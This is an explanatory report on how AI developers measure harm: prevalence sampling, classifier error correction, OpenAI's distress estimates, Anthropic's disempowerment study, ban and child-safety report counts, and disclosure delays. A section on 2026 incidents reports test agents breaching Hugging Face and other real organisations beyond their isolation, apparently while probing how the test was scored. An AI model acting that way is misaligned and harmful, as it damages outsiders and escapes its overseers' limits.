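Facebook's parent company, Meta, bases prevalence on views:

prevalence = estimated views of rule-breaking content / estimated views of all content

Meta estimates how often people see rule-breaking content by taking a random sample of views and having reviewers label the post that appeared in each one. The estimate is the share of sampled views that showed rule-breaking content, so each post counts in proportion to its views. YouTube's violative view rate works the same way for videos but leaves out spam, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. When YouTube (2021) introduced the metric, it put the rate at 0.16% to 0.18%, more than 70% lower than in the same quarter of 2017.

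A random sample includes content that no user reported and no software caught, but measuring rare violations precisely requires a very large sample. By the margin-of-error formula for test scores, estimating a range as narrow as YouTube's takes about 650,000 randomly chosen views. Companies can use fewer views if they sample more heavily where they expect violations and then correct for the uneven sampling. If a view in Facebook's Groups is five times as likely to enter the sample as a view in the main feed, it should count one-fifth as much in the estimate.

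Pinterest uses a model to predict which items are risky and samples those more often. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that this multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11.4 in three policy areas. Pinterest estimates the prevalence of violations daily but keeps the actual levels for sensitive policies confidential.

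Meta publishes its levels. The main changes in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) for the first half of the year are these:

| Type of content | Last quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Meta's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% | Language models closed gaps in enforcement |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |
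| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% | Real-world events |

The ranges account only for sampling error, and the explanations are Meta's own. Meta had announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, that its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence. Some of the reported fall in nudity could therefore come from a change in labelling.

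Google paid the statistician Arnold Barnett for an outside review of YouTube's method, which he called "thoroughly sensible" in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021). He worked from descriptions of the calculations and interviews with Google's staff rather than from the code. That is a limited check by a paid reviewer, but it is more than OpenAI described for its count of users in distress.

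Neither metric covers chatbots. Meta leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct, and nearly all chatbot conversations are private. Chatbot conversations are also harder to judge. A reviewer can usually tell from a photograph alone whether it breaks a rule on nudity, but the same diet advice may be fine for one user and dangerous for another who mentioned an eating disorder an hour earlier.

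### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI also estimated the rate of a third warning sign, emotional reliance on ChatGPT. The table converts this rate and those for suicidal planning and psychosis or mania into numbers of people, again using 800 million weekly users.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 1.2 million | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
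| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The third category probably depends most on where OpenAI sets the threshold. The company looks for signs such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every evening might be neglecting their friends, or might have no friends nearby.

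OpenAI also estimated that, in real use, its October update made answers that fell short of its standards about 80% less common for emotional reliance and 65% less common for the other two categories. It again gave no starting rates. The results also depend on the grader, since clinicians agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

Readers can easily mistake a test score for the missing failure rate in real use. According to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, OpenAI "admits" that ChatGPT fails to direct people to crisis resources 9% of the time. That figure appears to come from the 91% score on a test of hard conversations, which covered more than whether the model mentioned a crisis line.

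The October rates were still in use in August 2026. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applies the 0.15% rate to a newer count of 900 million weekly users and gets 1.35 million people. The increase of 150,000 comes entirely from user growth. The true rate could have risen or fallen by then, because OpenAI had changed its models and gained 100 million users, who may differ from the earlier ones.

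OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. These test results are more recent than any published figure for how many real people show signs of crisis.

A developer can estimate how often a new model would fail in ordinary use by testing it on a random sample of conversations that people had with the old one. The developer removes identifying details, has the new model write the next reply and grades that reply. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks also come from real conversations, but OpenAI chose hard ones, so the scores don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

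Random replay has a weakness too, because the user's earlier messages were replies to the old model. If the old model spent twenty replies encouraging someone's belief that their neighbours are spying on them, the test shows how the new model would write the twenty-first, but not whether the conversation would have reached that point with the new model from the start.

### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

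According to The New Republic, Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that the effects of its products on mental health and social behaviour "are not yet fully understood". Some of its researchers and two outside co-authors had already tried to measure part of the problem in a paper published in January 2026. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025.

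Sharma and colleagues count a person as disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are wrong, or that their moral judgments or actions don't fit their own values. Because a transcript rarely shows what somebody values, the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. If a woman asks Claude to write a message ending her relationship and then sends it, an outsider can't tell whether she wanted to end it.

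A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations that were irrelevant, such as purely technical work, or that involved malicious users. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of three scales. It also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user returning to say they regretted sending a message.

| Type of potential | What counts as severe | Severe cases, share of conversations | Signs it had happened |
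| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distorted view of reality | Claude confirms delusional beliefs or provides fabricated information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgment | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None detected |
| Distorted action | The user leaves many decisions and actions to Claude | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

The last column covers moderate as well as severe cases, so its figures can't be divided by those in the column before it. Sharma and colleagues think the figures in the last column are probably too low, because people may never notice the harm or may not tell Claude about it. In one group of conversations about conspiracy theories, most users who had acted on their beliefs still held them.

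About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 such conversations, and 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The 100 million is an assumption, not Claude's actual volume, so neither number is a count of affected Claude users.

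Sampling error hardly matters with 1.5 million conversations. A rate of 0.076% corresponds to about 1,100 conversations, with a margin of error of about 0.004 percentage points. Classifier mistakes could matter far more. More than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one severity level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level on every conversation that wasn't severe. Because the test accepts one-level errors, it doesn't measure how often Opus 4.5 confuses moderate cases with severe ones, which readers need to know to interpret the 0.076% rate.

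The choice of cut-off also changes which problem looks most common. Distorted action was the rarest of the three at the severe level, but when Sharma and colleagues combined moderate and severe cases for closer study, they had 13,172 conversations with potential for distorted action and 7,200 with potential for a distorted view of reality.

The mix of users also affects the overall rate. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of the total. If programmers doubled their use and nobody else changed theirs, the overall rate could fall by more than a quarter without anyone becoming safer, while the rate for each topic stayed the same.

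Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a different set of conversations, those on which users had given feedback. Moderate or severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. They don't know why, and a change in who gives feedback could explain it. Users were also more likely than average to give a thumbs-up to conversations with this potential. A company that judged its product by user approval could therefore make this kind of harm more common while its approval ratings improved.

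Anthropic's earlier study of emotional use (McCain et al., 2025) classed 2.9% of Claude.ai conversations as affective, meaning that people came for things like counselling, coaching or companionship. This figure measures what conversations were about, which is a wider category than signs of harm, and many of those people presumably got what they needed.

None of Anthropic's percentages can be set directly against OpenAI's, because OpenAI's main rates are shares of users and Anthropic's are shares of conversations.

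### Classifier errors and rare events

As with the graders in safety tests, a classifier's errors matter most when what it looks for is rare. Suppose 0.15% of a million users really show a warning sign, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Show the sign | Don't show it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged users | 1,350 | About 1,000 | About 2,350 |

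The developer would report a rate of about 0.235%, more than 1.5 times the true rate, and about 43% of the flagged users would be false alarms. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a rare disease. It accepts some false alarms because a stricter classifier would miss too many people in danger. That is sensible for offering help, but it makes the raw count a poor estimate of the true rate.

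A developer that knows its classifier's error rates can correct the result. Dobi and colleagues give the standard formula, known as Rogan–Gladen:

true rate = (measured rate − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate)

The detection rate is the share of real cases that the classifier catches, and the false-flag rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. In the example, (0.235% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) is 0.15%.

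The formula is simple, but the false-flag rate is hard to measure precisely enough. A measured rate of 0.235% implies a true rate of about 0.21% if the false-flag rate is 0.05%, but about 0.09% if it is 0.15%. An error of one case in 2,000 in the false-flag rate, in either direction, changes the estimate by more than a third.

Suppose the developer checks 1,000 conversations that people have labelled harmless, and the classifier flags none of them. By the rule of thumb for tests without failures, the false-flag rate could still be as high as 0.3%. That is higher than the measured rate, so the check can't rule out that every flag is false. To estimate a false-flag rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points, the developer would need around 96,000 harmless conversations.

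False flags inflate rates for users even more than rates for messages. ChatGPT's users sent about 26 messages a week each in mid-2025. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of messages, independently of one another, about 2.6% of harmless users would get at least one false flag every week. That is about 17 times OpenAI's 0.15%, so OpenAI must have a much more accurate classifier or check flags further before counting users. OpenAI gives neither error rate in its post and doesn't mention correcting for errors.

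Pinterest usually leaves its main metric uncorrected too, and has people check some of the labels to track the error rates over time. The uncorrected metric can be used to follow a trend as long as the error rates stay roughly constant, though its level may still be wrong.

### How a change of method can hide a trend

The classifier's error rates often change. Suppose the true rate in the example falls by a fifth, from 0.15% to 0.12%, while a new version of the classifier wrongly flags 0.13% of harmless users instead of 0.1%. The measured rate rises slightly, from 0.235% to 0.238%, so the developer reports a worse figure even though the true rate improved.

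Meta has attributed increases in the measured prevalence of harmful content to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. On Instagram, the figure for nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, an increase of about half. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) gave the same explanation for an earlier rise in violent content on Facebook.

A change in the rules can have the same effect. YouTube tightened its gambling policy in early 2025, and the violative view rate rose slightly, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. The rate could have risen even if people were watching the same videos as before. A chatbot developer's figure for suicidal intent would also change if the developer started or stopped counting "I can't do this any more" as a sign of it.

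A developer that changes its measurement method can keep its figures comparable by running the old and new methods on the same sample and publishing both results. If the old method gives 0.15% and the new one 0.22% for the same week, readers know that the difference comes from the method and can adjust the earlier figures. Pinterest does something like this internally when it replaces the model that guides its sampling. Publishing both results would be more useful than OpenAI's warning that its later figures might not be comparable.

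### Causes and harms outside the conversation

Even a perfectly measured rate of distress can't show what caused it. Many people were suicidal before they opened ChatGPT, and some may have opened it for that reason. A rising rate could mean that the product makes people worse or that more people in trouble trust it enough to talk. NPR quotes the psychologist Vaile Wright, who thinks chatbots appeal to people who feel they would burden others with their problems.

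Digital Trends cites a Wall Street Journal count of at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025, but notes that these links don't prove the chatbot caused them. Comparing similar groups would give better evidence. For example, a developer could give a safer model to a randomly chosen half of its users first and check whether signs of crisis became less common in that half over the following weeks. This would show the effect of the change, but not the effect of using a chatbot at all.

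Some of the worst outcomes never appear in conversation data. Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, died by suicide in February 2025. For months she had talked about her distress with ChatGPT, which played a therapist called Harry, while her family, her best friend and her human therapist didn't know she was suicidal. Her family learned about the conversations months after her death, when her friend looked through her laptop. OpenAI could have detected warning signs in the conversations, but it couldn't have learned from them that she had died. In a weekly rate of users who show such signs, she would have counted the same as a user who had a bad night and called a crisis line.

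A correct flag also helps only if somebody acts on it. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that the system had failed at this step. Harm to third parties is even harder to count, because the person hurt may never have used the chatbot. For example, a user might send an ex-partner a cruel message that Claude wrote, or a pensioner might lose money to a scam that a chatbot helped write.

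### Customers whose data developers don't keep

Random sampling also requires access to the conversations. Many businesses want zero data retention, where the developer analyses prompts and answers as they come in and then discards them. Sharma and colleagues studied only consumer conversations, although Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses.

Under zero retention, a developer can still count warning signs by running a classifier on each request and keeping only a tally. But nobody can later check the labels or apply a new definition to past conversations. Growth metrics don't have this problem, because a developer can bill for tokens without keeping the text.

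Zero retention makes some misuse hard to detect. An attacker can split a job into steps that look innocent, such as listing a company's servers on Monday and testing a password on Thursday. Misuse of stolen credentials is also hard to detect, because each request made with a stolen key looks ordinary, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains. In June 2026, Anthropic therefore announced that it would keep all data from its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days. It did not apply the rule to its newest Opus model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

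Anthropic admitted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, and they didn't. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that OpenAI offers zero retention to eligible customers even for its most advanced models. OpenAI is also testing a system that would hide these customers' conversations from the company while the model is working on them. If the system hides them completely, OpenAI won't be able to sample those conversations for human review.

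In November 2026, Anthropic began rolling out a compromise that lets customers hold the data for the 30 days in their own cloud storage. Automated systems scan it for patterns across many requests and alert the customer. The alert goes into a case file that contains no prompts or answers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Anthropic also receives an alert, but its staff can't read the conversation behind it.

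This alert system should catch attacks that would be missed under zero retention, but it doesn't give Anthropic a usable harm rate, because the company could count the alerts without knowing whether 5% or 50% of them were false. Customers could help by reporting to Anthropic how many alerts they had investigated and how many were correct. To measure how much the system misses, they would also have to check a random sample of the conversations that raised no alert.

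## Enforcement counts and incident reports

Developers can count the accounts they close even if they can't measure how much misuse they miss. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous half-year. Many more people may be abusing Claude, or Anthropic may have become much better at catching them, but readers can't tell which from the published figures.

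### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes its enforcement figures on a regular schedule, unlike any of the run rates from early 2026. When it launched the Hub, it promised periodic figures on bans, appeals, reversed bans, child-safety reports and government requests for data, and it has since covered four consecutive half-years. The first figures, from Anthropic (2025), came out 58 days after the period ended, and the latest came out after 23 days.

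| Half-year | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Leaving mistakes aside, the number of bans is the product of three things:

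bans = accounts × share of accounts that break the rules × share of rule-breaking accounts that the developer catches

If all three doubled, bans would rise eightfold, about as much as they did in early 2026. Bans would also rise eightfold if Anthropic caught eight times as large a share of the same rule-breakers, and in that case the service would have become safer.

The count also rises when a developer bans accounts for more kinds of violation. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described bans for violations of its usage policy. By January, Anthropic (2026) had added violations of its consumer terms, its commercial terms and its policy on supported regions. Someone banned for using Claude for homework in an unsupported country could therefore be in the later figures but not the earlier ones. This might explain part of the rise from 690,000 to 1.45 million, unless Anthropic was already counting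 such bans and only updated its description. It doesn't explain the jump to 11.4 million, since the description stayed the same.

The total also counts accounts rather than people, so a spammer who opens a thousand accounts and loses them all adds a thousand to it. The Hub has no breakdown by type of violation, so outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from spam, fraud or users in unsupported countries. They also can't match the bans to the customers who brought in 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue while breaking its rules.

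Anthropic doesn't give the total number of accounts in the Hub, so readers can't calculate the share it banned. Sacra's estimate of about 40 million smaller customers is a poor substitute because it counts customers who brought in revenue over twelve months, and many of the banned accounts presumably never paid anything. Dividing the 11.4 million banned accounts by 40 million would suggest that Anthropic banned more than a quarter of its customers in six months.

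Users appealed about 3.5% of Anthropic's bans in each of the last two periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have become more willing to admit them. Some of the 42,000 reversals may also be of bans from 2025.

Those reversals don't show how many bans were wrong, because most banned users never appeal. If 10.6% of all bans were wrong, there would be about 1.2 million wrongful bans, which is probably far too high because people with a good case are more likely to appeal than spammers. Anthropic could get a much better estimate by having staff review a random sample of all bans.

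### OpenAI's child-safety reports per user

Anthropic and OpenAI count the reports they send to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for suspected child sexual exploitation. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. A year earlier, OpenAI had sent 75,027 reports covering 74,559 pieces.

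OpenAI's user figures allow a rough comparison. The 2025 study of ChatGPT implies about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, and NPR used a count of 900 million in August 2026.

| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports to NCMEC | 75,027 | 126,597 | +69% |
| Weekly ChatGPT users | About 700 million | About 900 million | +29% |
| Reports per million weekly users | 107 | 141 | +31% |

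On these figures, user growth explains less than half of the increase. But ChatGPT was growing quickly in early 2025, and the July count comes from just after the period ended. If ChatGPT averaged 550 million weekly users over those six months, the earlier rate was 136 per million users, and the rate then rose by only about 3%. User growth could therefore explain anywhere from well under half to nearly all of the increase. OpenAI could narrow this range by publishing its average number of weekly users for each half-year.

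The figure of 141 per million also doesn't measure the rate of harm. OpenAI may report the same user or image more than once, so one offender who uploads the same picture from five accounts could produce five reports. It also files supplementary reports when it has more information on serious cases. Offenders it never detects are missing from the count. The reports cover all of OpenAI's platforms, while the denominator covers only ChatGPT.

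The previous year's increase is much too large for user growth to explain. OpenAI sent 947 reports in the first half of 2024, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, so the number rose 79-fold in a year. Even if the user base had grown tenfold, reports per user would have risen about eightfold. The article warns that changes in automated moderation or in a company's reporting criteria can cause such increases.

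Anthropic's reports show the effect of new detection methods more directly. In mid-2025 the company looked only for known images, using hashes, digital fingerprints that let software recognise a file without anyone opening it. It later added classifiers that can recognise new material. It reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half.

Of the 15,079 reports Anthropic counted for the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matches, 2,018 came from the classifier for new material, and 193 concerned other matters such as grooming. Anthropic doesn't explain the remaining 254. It also switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports, so the apparent tripling since late 2025 is only approximate. Still, hash matches alone were 2.5 times the previous period's total, so the classifier probably wasn't the main cause of the latest rise.

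Changes in the law can affect the figures just as much. The REPORT Act of 2024 required online services to report the enticement and sex trafficking of children, as well as abuse material. Companies sent 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC attributes the increase to the new law and thinks the higher figure is closer to the real scale of the problem.

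A falling count is no easier to interpret than a rising one, because it can mean either fewer incidents or less effort to find them. In April 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office announced that she had written to Google, Microsoft, Discord and X about a "puzzling and alarming" drop in their reports. She suspected that the companies were looking less hard.

### Why child abuse material is counted better

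Companies count child sexual abuse material better than most other misuse because US law requires them to report it. A company that becomes aware of suspected abuse material, enticement or trafficking on its service must tell the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), as NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* explains. Companies that knowingly fail to report can be fined. Developers have no comparable duty to report every case of fraud or hacking they find to a central body.

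Because companies all report to NCMEC, they use the same form, and an outside organisation sees all the reports. NCMEC publishes totals for each company and names those whose reports often contain too little information to use. For 2025, the companies it listed for omitting the information needed to locate the offence from more than half of their reports included Amazon AI Services, xAI and Character Technologies, which runs a service for chatting with fictional characters.

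NCMEC received 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, about 1.1 million of them from Amazon AI Services, which had scanned its models' training data. None of Amazon's reports gave police enough information to act on. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, Amazon then had people review the reports and found that 99.6% were false alarms and only 4,376 were confirmed abuse material.

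The rest of the total is uncertain too. In more than 133,000 of the other reports, NCMEC couldn't tell how anyone had used AI. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* points out that companies tick the reporting form's "Generative AI" box for different reasons. One company may tick it because a user generated an image, and another because it found an old photograph in its training data.

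NCMEC's figures also depend on how hard companies look. Companies must report only what they become aware of, and they can choose whether to use NCMEC's list of hashes. By the end of 2025, only 78 companies had access to the list, while more than 2,000 had registered to make reports. Just over 300 made at least one report that year.

The legal duty to report has produced better records but not a harm rate. Fewer than half of the 29.4 million images that companies sent to NCMEC in 2025 were unique. One child's pictures have appeared more than 1.4 million times in the submissions NCMEC has received over 20 years. Neither the number of reports nor the number of files approximates the number of abused children.

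### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The table covers the number of reports to NCMEC and the number of banned accounts. A company marked "Not found" may still publish the figure somewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI sell little besides AI, so nearly all of their totals relate to AI. Bigger companies' totals can include decades-old email and social media services.

| Developer | Latest count of reports to NCMEC | AI products only? | Total of banned accounts on AI products |
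| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 15,079 (January–June 2026) | Yes | 11.4 million (January–June 2026) |
| OpenAI | 126,597 (January–June 2026) | Yes | Not found |
| xAI | More than 127,000 (1 January to 22 April 2026) | Apparently | Not found |
| Google | Company-wide count | No, and Google doesn't state the AI share | Not found |
| Meta | Nearly 11 million (2025) | No | Not found |
| Microsoft | Not found for AI products | | Not found |

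xAI's figures come from a letter to the Senate. Senator Chuck Grassley had asked eight companies about their child-safety reporting, and Fernández (2026), who handles government affairs for xAI in the Americas, replied that it had sent more than 135,000 reports in 2025. By 22 April 2026 it had nearly matched that number for the new year, which works out at about three times the daily rate of 2025.

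The letter also shows that reports can far outnumber the people reported. xAI resubmitted reports on 28,255 users with more complete information. If those users accounted for all of its 2025 reports, xAI filed an average of nearly five on each. It sent about as many reports in under four months as OpenAI did in six, although Grok almost certainly has far fewer users than ChatGPT. Filing many reports on the same person may explain part of xAI's higher number of reports relative to its user base.

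At first, more than 90% of those reports were not actionable by police, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. NCMEC wrote to Grassley that many companies "regularly tout" how many reports they submit without disclosing that millions lack basic information. By late summer 2026, after the inquiry, NCMEC found that all eight companies had made substantial improvements. A count of reports wouldn't show that progress, and Amazon's count would fall because it withdrew its false alarms.

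### Threat reports

For fraud, hacking and covert propaganda, developers mostly publish what they call threat reports, which describe selected cases. OpenAI began publishing them in February 2024. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The Hub also links to Anthropic's threat reports.

An enforcement count such as "forty networks" is hard to interpret because a network could be three people or three hundred. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China but doesn't give the number of accounts in either. OpenAI also didn't disclose the number of accounts in the Russian and Iranian operations in its October report, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most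 complex' influence operation*.

Unlike ban totals, the cases include an estimate of the effect. OpenAI uses a six-level scale for how far an influence operation spreads. It put the Chinese activity in June at the lowest level because it stayed on one platform and most of the posts got little or no response. The Russian operation in October reached level five, the first that OpenAI had rated so highly. It had set up a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and had probably prompted politicians in several countries to comment in public. A table of banned accounts would make a few dozen accounts behind the Russian campaign look less important than a thousand spammers.

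OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and can have an interest in the choice. One of the Chinese campaigns in June attacked the building of data centres in the United States, and the other was linked to false claims about OpenAI's own security. OpenAI needs data centres and public trust, so it benefits when readers associate criticism of data centres or of its security with foreign propaganda. The published cases are therefore a poor guide to how common each kind of misuse is. If half of the cases published next year concern China, China's share of all misuse could still be small. This interest doesn't make the findings false, and OpenAI stated plainly that the campaigns had little effect.

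### Four incidents in 2026

Threat reports describe people misusing a model. In 2026 developers also had to explain incidents in which their models did things to outsiders that no customer had asked for. These incidents are best read as case reports, like a doctor's account of one patient's unexpected reaction to a drug. A good case report can show that something is possible and how it happened, but not how common it is.

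The most thoroughly documented incident began in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of hacking skills. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. In a yearly total of incidents, this attack would count as one, as would a single agent opening a file it shouldn't have.

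Anthropic's case also began with tests. According to Anadolu Agency, the company disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests that it had set up wrongly, some as early as April. The other two cases in the table involve an incident at Google and an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

| Incident | Event | Discovery by the developer | Disclosure | Who disclosed it |
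| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack); 26 August (OpenAI's technical report) | Hugging Face first, OpenAI later |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Not found | 10 September (to the government) | Not found |
| Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models | From April | Not found | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google's case | Not found | Not found | After a press report | The press first, then Google |

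The Hugging Face dates are unusual because they separate discovery from disclosure. The victim announced the attack three days after it ended. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days later, so it could not have disclosed its role before then. For the same reason, any count that relies on a developer discovering its own incidents will miss some.

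In the Medicare case, the developer told the Australian government twelve weeks after the event. Without the date of discovery, outsiders can't tell whether the developer was slow to detect the problem or slow to report it. If it noticed the problem only on 9 September, it gave warning quickly once it knew what its system had done. If it had known since June, it waited most of the summer to tell the government.

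Anthropic's disclosure came at least three months after the earliest of its tests. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the case itself and for covering all three organisations. But a count of second-quarter incidents on 30 June would have missed both Anthropic's April tests and the Medicare event. Financial figures arrive faster. Anthropic published its third-quarter revenue on 2 November, 33 days after the quarter ended.

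### Reasons for waiting

Developers delay disclosure mainly to allow time for an investigation and to protect those affected, and both are serious reasons. In the Hugging Face case, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and an announcement in the first week could easily have given the wrong cause. Publishing the details of a break-in before the victim has fixed the flaw helps the next attacker. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it in public, and by that standard twelve weeks is not excessive.

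These are reasons to withhold details from the public, but they don't justify delaying a private warning to the victim, who needs to know quickly to close the gap and check for damage. A developer can warn the victim on the day it finds out, announce within a week or two that something happened, and publish the full account after the investigation. The Hugging Face case roughly followed these stages, but only because the victim spoke first.

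Developers have other reasons to delay reporting an incident, which they are less likely to mention. A report can embarrass a developer just before a product launch or share sale, and where no law sets a deadline, the developer can choose the date. The developer that searches its records most carefully will also find the most incidents and may look like the most dangerous company. Ban counts have the same problem, but incident reports involve a handful of cases instead of millions, so a single extra search can double the total.

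The four cases in the table also lack a denominator, such as the number of test runs or hours of agent activity, so readers can't use them to rank the companies.

Google's case is the most worrying for anyone who relies on voluntary disclosure. The company confirmed it after the press reported it, and might eventually have published it anyway. But outsiders cannot know how many similar cases, at Google or elsewhere, no reporter has heard about.

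## What outside assessments of disclosure find

Outsiders can check what developers publish, but they can't count undisclosed incidents. In April 2026 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with companies, universities and campaign groups, concluded that the public has more information than ever on how people use AI but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Other assessments mostly support this conclusion, although they score different things and sometimes rank the same company very differently.

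### More about usage than about harm

For the Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. They covered 13 organisations that provide foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many other products run on. They divided four practices into 19 smaller activities, as Smith (2026) explains in *Report on foundation model impacts released*. They rated how much progress the leading organisations and the rest had made since 2025.

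| Practice | Leading organisations | The rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing usage information | Significant | "Limited" in one table, "moderate" in another |
| Supporting and sharing research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

The partnership's web summary gives two different ratings for usage. "Limited" fits better with its written finding that the rest of the field often lags, but that finding covers all four practices, so it doesn't show which rating is right.

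The ratings describe change rather than level, so an organisation that published nothing last year and two pages this year may have made more progress than one that has published good figures all along. The partnership is not a complete outsider, since its founders include Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta and Microsoft, which are all among the 13 organisations. The sample does not include xAI.

According to the Partnership on AI, developers report child sexual abuse material, but nobody outside the companies knows how common other kinds of misuse are. This slightly overstates what the reports reveal, because the number sent to NCMEC doesn't show how common abuse material is. OpenAI's estimates of users in distress and Anthropic's study of disempowerment come closest to measuring how common a problem is, but they cover warning signs in two companies' consumer products, and neither company has promised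 to publish these figures regularly.

The partnership also found that developers collect feedback on security risks more eagerly than on broader safety concerns. For instance, a developer might pay a hacker who finds a jailbreak but have no comparable way for a parent to report that their child became dependent on a chatbot.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), part of an annual project by researchers from Stanford and other universities, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each, such as whether a company discloses how its usage divides between consumers and businesses. Two team members independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion.

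The table shows the share of points that selected companies earned in three areas. "Impact" here mostly means who uses a model and in which products.

| Company | Usage data | Impact | Monitoring after release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writer | 100% | 86% | 86% |
| IBM | 80% | 86% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 60% | 29% | 57% |
| OpenAI | 20% | 14% | 71% |
| Google | 0% | 29% | 43% |
| Meta | 0% | 14% | 29% |
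| Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 companies | 25% | 29% | 43% |

Usage data has only five indicators, so a single new disclosure raises a company's score there by 20 percentage points.

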